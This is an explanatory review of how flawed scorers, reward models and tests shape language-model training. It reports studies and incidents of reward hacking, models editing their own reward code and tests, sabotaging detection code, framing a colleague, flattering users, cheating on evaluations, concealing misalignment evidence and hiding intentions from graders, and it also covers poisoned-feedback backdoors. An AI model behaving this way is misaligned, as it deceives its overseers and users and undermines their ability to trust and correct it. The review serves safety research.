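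The model had read about the five biases in the documents, but DPO had never rewarded it for using them. It had therefore learned a general aim of applying what it knew about a scorer's preferences. Ordinary training might not produce the same aim, because no real reward model had these biases and the classifier directly rewarded the model for exploiting biases.

Marks and colleagues gave the original model to four teams who knew nothing about its training. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and they found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send it prompts and did not find the objective. In the replication, an automated interrogator often got the model to confess before the concealment stage but almost never afterwards, even when the interrogator already knew the biases.

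Later tools do better. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, ran a model trained to have these biases and the original model on ordinary text, then listed the tokens whose logits had risen most. One pass produced words related to about a third of the biases. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, gave the replicated model a small set of extra weights that they could switch on after it had answered, and trained these weights to review the answer honestly. The best version flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and passed 95.3% of the clean ones. Without the added weights, the model never admitted to exploiting anything.

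An ordinary Llama model flagged 46.1% of the exploiting answers and passed 98.3% of the clean ones, so some of the habits must look odd to any reader. Dietz and colleagues nonetheless describe the biases as invisible to outside reviewers, because they are fictional. Reflexivity scores also call for caution, since the same network judged its own answers in opposite ways depending on which training determined its reply.

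### From flattery to changing the reward

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) had already asked, in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, whether learning mild gaming leads a model to more serious gaming. They trained a model from the Claude 2 generation on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from agreeing with a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They did not train it on the final task, in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward.

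The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%, and in seven of these it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. A model trained without the earlier stages never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. Retraining the model not to flatter made the tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. The tasks were artificial and made ways of gaming them easy to find, so the experiment is better evidence that this kind of generalization can happen than of how often it would.

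Models have since become much better at working out how a task will be graded. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that reward hacking is therefore no longer just a collection of local bugs. The most important evidence for this comes from training on programming tasks.

### Cheating on coding tests

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues used coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The scorer was a set of automated tests that a program could pass without solving the problem, for example by exiting with a success code before any test ran. The researchers chose tasks they knew were vulnerable, told the model about the exploits in the prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained it by reinforcement learning.

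When the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. In half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims. When it worked on code meant to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time. Standard safety training with chat-like prompts made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it used tools.

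The researchers then told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated almost every time, but its wider misbehavior fell by 75–90%. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its pretraining text to associate cheating with bad character, and that permission breaks this association. If so, the score alone does not determine what a policy learns, since the same tests rewarded the same exploits in both cases but the resulting models behaved very differently.

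### Repeating the study with open models

Other researchers could not check this result directly because the model's weights and training tasks were not public. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with two sizes each of the open models Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. All four models learned to cheat under most training settings when the prompt described the exploits. When only the synthetic documents described them, the Olmo models learned to cheat but the GPT-OSS models did not.

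The wider misbehavior was much less consistent. The table includes some of the most misaligned runs in which the prompt described the exploits, and all the runs that learned to cheat from documents alone. The last column is for an evaluation in which the model is a trading assistant that can invent a compliance violation by a human colleague, which would lead the firm to give the AI system a larger role.

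| Model | Source of the exploits | Average misalignment rate, six evaluations | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | Documents | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Documents | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | Documents | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | Documents | 5.7% | 15% |

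The higher averages come mostly from that one evaluation, which contributes nearly 11 of the 12.8 points in the worst run. The synthetic documents also raised the misalignment rate of two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, which had not happened in the original study. Part of the change in those two models may therefore come from training on documents about cheating rather than from being rewarded for it.

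In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and trained the model five times under each condition. Their misalignment score averages ten measures and runs from 0 to 1. Models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36, except those whose prompts included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Those scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged all ten measures, so a bias in its judgments could affect the whole comparison.

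The UK study did not find this benefit from inoculation. A prompt that asked the model to cheat gave the highest average misalignment rate. But Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that the rates were too low and the margins of error too wide to conclude much from this. Jose and Stastny's result is therefore more informative, although it covers only one model and one set of tasks.

### Approval that does not protect

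An inoculation prompt works only if the developer controls the prompts used in training. Jose and Stastny also tried to train the same attitude toward reward hacking into the model beforehand, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented it as a useful way to find and fix weaknesses. They then ran the reinforcement learning without an inoculation prompt.

The documents seemed to work. The model spoke favorably of reward hacking when asked directly, mostly held that view when challenged, and rated its own cheating outputs more favorably than the original model did. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs. The lowest was higher than any score from the models that had received neither documents nor inoculation.

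This result is a problem for any score based on whether a model endorses its own output, because such a score would have risen for the model that later behaved worse. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the association between reward hacking and misconduct instead of breaking it. In a control experiment, they used documents to link reward hacking with a preference for judging actions by their consequences, an association the model did not already have. Learning to cheat then shifted the model's ethical reasoning in that direction. So documents can influence what a model learns from a flawed scorer, but here they failed to override an existing association.

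*Conditional misalignment* warns that common remedies can merely hide misbehavior behind a contextual trigger, and this may be true of inoculation prompts. If so, the obvious trigger to test would be a prompt that resembles the one used in training. An evaluation with only ordinary prompts could miss a model that still misbehaves whenever someone tells it that the rules are relaxed.

### Poisoned reward models

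The scorer's flaw in the coding experiments came from the tests by accident, but an attacker can also introduce one on purpose. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, considered a dishonest labeler who adds a secret word to some prompts and marks the harmful answer as the better one. A reward model trained on these labels learns to rate harmful answers highly when the word is present. A policy trained on its scores can then learn to give harmful answers to anyone who uses the word and behave normally otherwise.

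Corrupting the reward model took much less poisoned data than corrupting the policy. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons badly damaged the reward model's ability to recognize harmful answers to prompts with the secret word, but the attacker had to poison about 5% to reliably corrupt the policy too. The models are now old and had at most 13 billion parameters, but the gap shows that a flaw in a scorer does not automatically pass to the policy.

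### Traits that travel through ratings

A judge model can have a tendency that nobody planted in its labels. If it rates only harmless text, it might seem unable to pass that tendency on. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested this with lists of numbers. A neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B, the student, continued each number sequence in five ways. A second copy, prompted to love a particular animal, served as the judge. For each continuation, the program computed

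log P(continuation | animal-loving prompt) − log P(continuation | neutral prompt)

It labeled the continuation with the highest difference as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. After DPO on these labels, the student favored the judge's animal more in multiple-choice questions than a control model did. When the researchers swapped the labels, the student favored that animal less. The effect was clear for cats and lions but weak for pandas. In some cases, a second round of training strengthened the effect.

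The paper describes the labels as carrying one bit each, but choosing the best and worst of five continuations allows 20 outcomes, or about 4.3 bits per prompt. More importantly, subtracting the neutral score removes nearly everything the judge would ordinarily respond to. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) estimates that such a subtraction would remove 96% to 99.6% of a judge's effect in its own experiments. The signal would be much weaker if a developer used the judge's ordinary score.

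Kim and Choi therefore trained on the full score. Their students, with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, wrote lists of invented words or numbers in groups of eight. The reward for each list was the log-probability the judge gave it. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model with a preference for one animal. A second training run used the same starting weights and prompts, but a judge with a preference for a different animal. Comparing the two students cancels out the changes that any judge would have caused.

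The experiment covered 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, two of which were excluded because their lists were unsuitable. In 17 of the other 46, there was a statistically significant shift towards the judge's animal. Removing only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges eliminated the shift, which is strong evidence that the ratings caused it.

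The shifts were small. In one of the stronger cases, the relative likelihood of the two animals' names differed by about 18% between the two students, but the animals they named when asked hardly changed. The judges also passed on only partly a preference for the animal. They favored invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and whether they favored larger or smaller numbers depended on the animal. Telling a judge to hate the animal rather than love it mostly left the number preferences unchanged. In a test on six combinations, the trait passed to the student in five when the judge was told to love the animal, in three when it was told to hate the animal, and in two when its prompt only mentioned the animal.

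The formula at the start of this section explains why the judge and student have to be closely related. The judge passes on a trait only if the candidates it overrates are the ones that move the student towards that trait. Judges from the other model family had the same preferences, but these led them to favor different lists. They changed the student in other ways, but Kim and Choi detected no transfer of the trait.

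In the experiments by Malik and colleagues, policies trained best with a scorer from their own line of models, but hidden traits also pass most easily between related models. A related judge is also a poor safeguard against ordinary errors. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), judges lost accuracy when the prompt included a misleading cue, such as a hint that most people preferred one answer. A check of the verdict by a second model from the same family recovered only a fraction of the loss, and the best checker from another family depended on the type of cue. Developers could train with a related scorer and test the resulting policy with unrelated judges, although *Chain-of-Models* measured judging, not training.

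Kim and Choi also tried judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers. They report that these tendencies carried over to the students' answers, and that measurements made before training helped predict where this would happen. These tendencies are closer to a real danger than a preference for elephants, but the students were still very small, and the judge's score was a log-probability. Most developers ask a judge model for a written rating, which has far fewer possible values and may carry less of this signal. Magistrali and colleagues ran only preliminary tests of judges that reply in text.

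The experiments have shown that a judge can pass a narrow trait to a small, closely related model through scores on unrelated text, but not that it can pass broadly harmful aims to a highly capable policy through ordinary ratings. The argument for that larger risk extrapolates from these results. Large training runs use far more ratings, so even a faint bias could add up, but stronger rewards for other behavior could also drown it out. Neither possibility has been tested at the scale of a commercial model.

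### Planted flaws and natural ones

A planted flaw is usually consistent and has little to do with quality. For example, a classifier might reward chocolate in an onion soup recipe, even though it doesn't improve the soup. Natural biases, such as a preference for longer answers, are harder to separate from quality. Exploiting them is rewarded less regularly, so a policy may learn to do it more slowly than with a planted flaw. Auditors would also find the exploitation harder to recognize, since the resulting answers look normal.

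Experiments with planted flaws can make auditing tools look better than they are. Kocher and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that models trained on one narrow subject are unrealistically easy to detect. When they mixed ordinary text into the training data, an older detection tool found fewer signs of what the model had learned. Their own method outperformed it at every mixture they tried, but they used at most two parts ordinary text to one part of the narrow training material, and a commercial model's training data is far more varied.

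Results from small models may overstate or understate what happens in large ones. In the UK study, GPT-OSS 120B was the largest of the four models, and learning to cheat from exploits described in its prompt barely increased its misbehavior. In further runs that used both prompts and documents, its misalignment rate fell. OpenAI had already trained that model extensively, so size may matter less than what a model learned before training with the flawed scorer.

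Longer training does not necessarily do more harm either. In the experiments by Jose and Stastny, misalignment stopped rising once the models cheated on nearly every problem. When all the candidates in a group cheat and get the same score, the advantage A is zero for each, and the weights stop changing. Training on a single set of tasks with a few exploits reaches that point quickly. Commercial training uses many kinds of task, so a policy that has exhausted one exploit may still raise its score by finding another.

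## What has been seen in deployed systems

Companies that sell language models publish little about their scorers. Outsiders learn about these scorers mostly from the notes beneath benchmark results and from accounts of what went wrong.

### Picking the best of several attempts

Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Researchers sampled many separate chains of reasoning for each question, and a learned scoring model picked one. With computation equivalent to 256 samples, accuracy reached 84.8% overall and 96.5% in physics. Accuracy kept improving beyond the limits of majority voting, so the scoring model must sometimes have chosen a less common answer, and been right more often than wrong when it did.

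Three months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) reported a similar method for programming. It was tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in open-source Python projects, where each fix is checked with tests the model cannot see. The system made several attempts at each problem and discarded those that broke the project's visible tests. An internal scoring model then chose among the rest. This raised Claude Opus 4's score from 72.5% to 79.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%.

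Those gains amount to about a quarter of the problems the models failed without selection. Anthropic doesn't report the number of attempts or the result of filtering by visible tests alone, so it is unclear how much the scoring model contributed. Anthropic also doesn't report how often at least one attempt was correct, which would show how many good fixes the scoring model missed.

Customers did not necessarily get these results. Anthropic said parallel sampling was not available in the newly released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Interconnects newsletter article *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* called the later presentation "arguably misleading" because some of the scores came from a version that users could not access. The figures are good evidence that a scoring model can help on questions with definite answers, but little evidence of what happens in ordinary use.

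The scorers that certainly affect users are those that developers use in training. OpenAI has said that it combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, some of these signals come from judge models, known as graders.

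### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. But training had built the flattery into the model's weights, so OpenAI had to restore the previous version's weights. It began on Monday, and the process took about 24 hours.

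OpenAI published two explanations. The shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which followed on May 2, gives more detail. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and how fresh its data was. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

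Changes that seem harmless separately can together make training favor flattery. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of signals. The main signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, and an added signal gives them 0.2 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights.) If the added signal has 20% of the total weight, the candid answer gets 0.84 and the flattering one 0.66. A second added signal with the same scores and weight would also look harmless if tested alone. With both in place, the main signal keeps only 60% of the weight, and the candid answer gets 0.68 while the flattering one gets 0.72.

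The example simplifies OpenAI's account, because the company named only one new reward signal and the other changes may have worked differently. For instance, OpenAI said that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. No evaluation in the release process measured flattery specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the user results, and later said this was the wrong decision.

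The user trial was a weak check for this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The new reward signal came from the same kind of rating, so a model trained to win approval would probably do well in the trial even if its answers were no better. It was the expert testers, judging by a different standard, who noticed something wrong. Experiments with gold scorers have the same weakness as the user trial when the gold scorer shares the proxy's errors.

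After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence was a tester's impression and the metrics looked good. It also promised to announce small updates and planned an optional early testing phase for some releases. These changes do not remove user ratings from the reward. OpenAI still considered the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Its first account also promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would be a better standard, but it is harder to measure, and people can be satisfied for a long time with advice that is bad for them.

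Outsiders can confirm only part of this explanation. Users saw the flattery, and the return to a more balanced version is good evidence that the update caused it. Neither fact establishes which part of the update was responsible. To test that, OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the new reward signal, and it has not published such a comparison. It called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". The explanation is plausible, partly because audits had already found scorers that favor agreement with the user, but it remains the developer's account.

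### Tests that reject correct programs

A benchmark's tests are scorers too, and their mistakes can distort comparisons between models even if nobody trains on them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of the benchmark that Anthropic had used. The audit covered the 138 of 500 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

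| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details of one particular solution | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description leaves out | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests try to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a program can do everything the description asks and still fail because it uses a different name. In another problem, the original programmer fixed three faults at once and wrote tests for all three, but the description given to the model covers only one.

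According to the opening summary of OpenAI's report, at least 59.4% of the problems had tests that reject correct solutions. The detailed section describes these problems more loosely, as having material issues in the tests, the description or both. The problems in the first two rows of the table, which make up 54.3%, clearly had tests that reject correct solutions. The other seven problems in the 59.4% may or may not have had such tests.

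These faults matter most when scores are high. A model that solved everything except the 82 faulty problems would score 83.6%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so most of the problems still unsolved could have been ones that a model cannot reliably solve from the description.

GPT-5.2 still solved 31 such problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model recalled the option from the software's public history in its written reasoning. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce either the original human fix or exact details of the description for some problems, so they had probably seen those problems in training. The benchmark therefore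 failed some correct programs and gave models credit for remembering answers.

OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the other 362. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that are too lenient. Models tend to pass tests that accept wrong programs, so problems with such tests are probably not among the 138. Finding them would require reviewing solutions that passed.

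Other people can check the faults because the problems and tests are public, unlike the reward signals behind GPT-4o. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, also rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

The audit also makes Anthropic's gains from selection harder to interpret. If the scoring model's training data included the original fixes, the model could favor attempts that resemble them, and so select correct ones without being good at evaluating code. Nobody has shown that this happened. A test on private problems, which could not have been in the training data, would be more convincing.

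### When cheating determines the result

Models can also exploit the tests deliberately. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude 4 models were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks especially prone to them. It gave no absolute rates, so the drop could be from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%.

By June 2026 such behavior had made one important measurement almost meaningless. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half of the time. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task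 forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

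Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the highest figure is nearly seven working weeks. The lowest is roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Counting cheating as failure is a sensible rule for deciding whether a model did the task, but it does not give a reliable lower or upper limit on ability. The 11.3-hour estimate is too low if the model would have solved some of the tasks honestly without the shortcut, and too high if METR missed some of the cheating. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that the estimate depends on. METR therefore relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

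METR thinks the cheating rate can depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, not only on the model. The evaluation also does not show how the model came to cheat. Laboratory work has shown that training on tests with loopholes can teach a model to cheat, but METR reported nothing about which rewards GPT-5.6 Sol had received.

The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for taking part was to learn how an evaluation's scorer worked.

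### Hiding the reasoning from the grader

METR knew a good deal about what GPT-5.6 Sol was doing because it could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. This reasoning is useful for finding cheating only if the model has not learned to leave its intentions out. OpenAI says it therefore hides the chain of thought from the automated graders that help set the reward.

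Suppose a task pays one point for passing its tests, and a grader deducts a point whenever it recognizes cheating. Suppose also that the grader can recognize a cheat only if the reasoning mentions it. The rewards would be:

| What the model does | Grader reads the reasoning | Grader does not read it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly and fails | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats, and mentions it in its reasoning | 0 | 1 |
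| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |

If the grader reads the reasoning, the model gets the most reward by cheating without mentioning it there. If the grader doesn't read the reasoning, cheating gets the same reward whether or not the model mentions it, so the reward gives the model no reason to conceal it. But with less information, the grader rewards some cheating it would otherwise have caught. A separate monitor then has to read the reasoning and report what it finds without affecting the reward. Hiding the reasoning from the grader may still leave some pressure to conceal cheating, since the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, and training on one could change the other.

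OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that a model that intends to cheat is easier to monitor if it states that intention. The company says it now measures this during training and again before release.

METR counted OpenAI's restraint in this respect as a good sign. It was also somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to detect and report it. METR could become more worried if later models showed far less misbehavior, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. One incident that OpenAI reported gave some grounds for this concern, because the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

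Developers have not always kept to the rule against scoring the chain of thought. OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally scored it in some of the training of recent models, and presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, reviewed the analysis and mostly agreed with it.

Anthropic has accidentally exposed chains of thought to the reward function more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. One technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought in the training of Claude Mythos and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number in the training of Opus 4.6. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after finding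 the earlier error.

The disclosures show that a developer can intend to keep a model's reasoning away from its scorers and fail for a long time to notice that the scorers are seeing it. This exposure may not have caused harm. If the reward function happened to ignore what the reasoning said, the model would have learned nothing about concealment from the exposure. To determine whether it did, an investigator would need to know what the function rewarded and compare models trained with and without the exposure.

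### What outsiders can examine

These cases show that scorers and tests fail in commercial systems, but not how often, because companies mostly choose which failures to describe and undetected failures go unreported. A company that monitors its models closely and publishes what it finds can therefore look worse than one that does neither.

The cause of a failure is harder to establish than the failure itself, because outsiders seldom see the scorer. METR received the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, but under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. It also warns that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. For the Hugging Face incident, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six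 days at OpenAI. Their agreement covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, but not the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or of its own investigation.

OpenAI widened assessors' access in November 2026 by signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can receive source code, training data and unreleased model versions, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. The published descriptions do not specifically mention reward models or graders, though the source code and training data could include them.

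Apollo's part is the most relevant to scorers because one of its two reports will cover training incentives, including whether training rewarded models for working against their developers' safeguards. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

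The terms also limit what readers will be able to check. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can say how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns about the rewards from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
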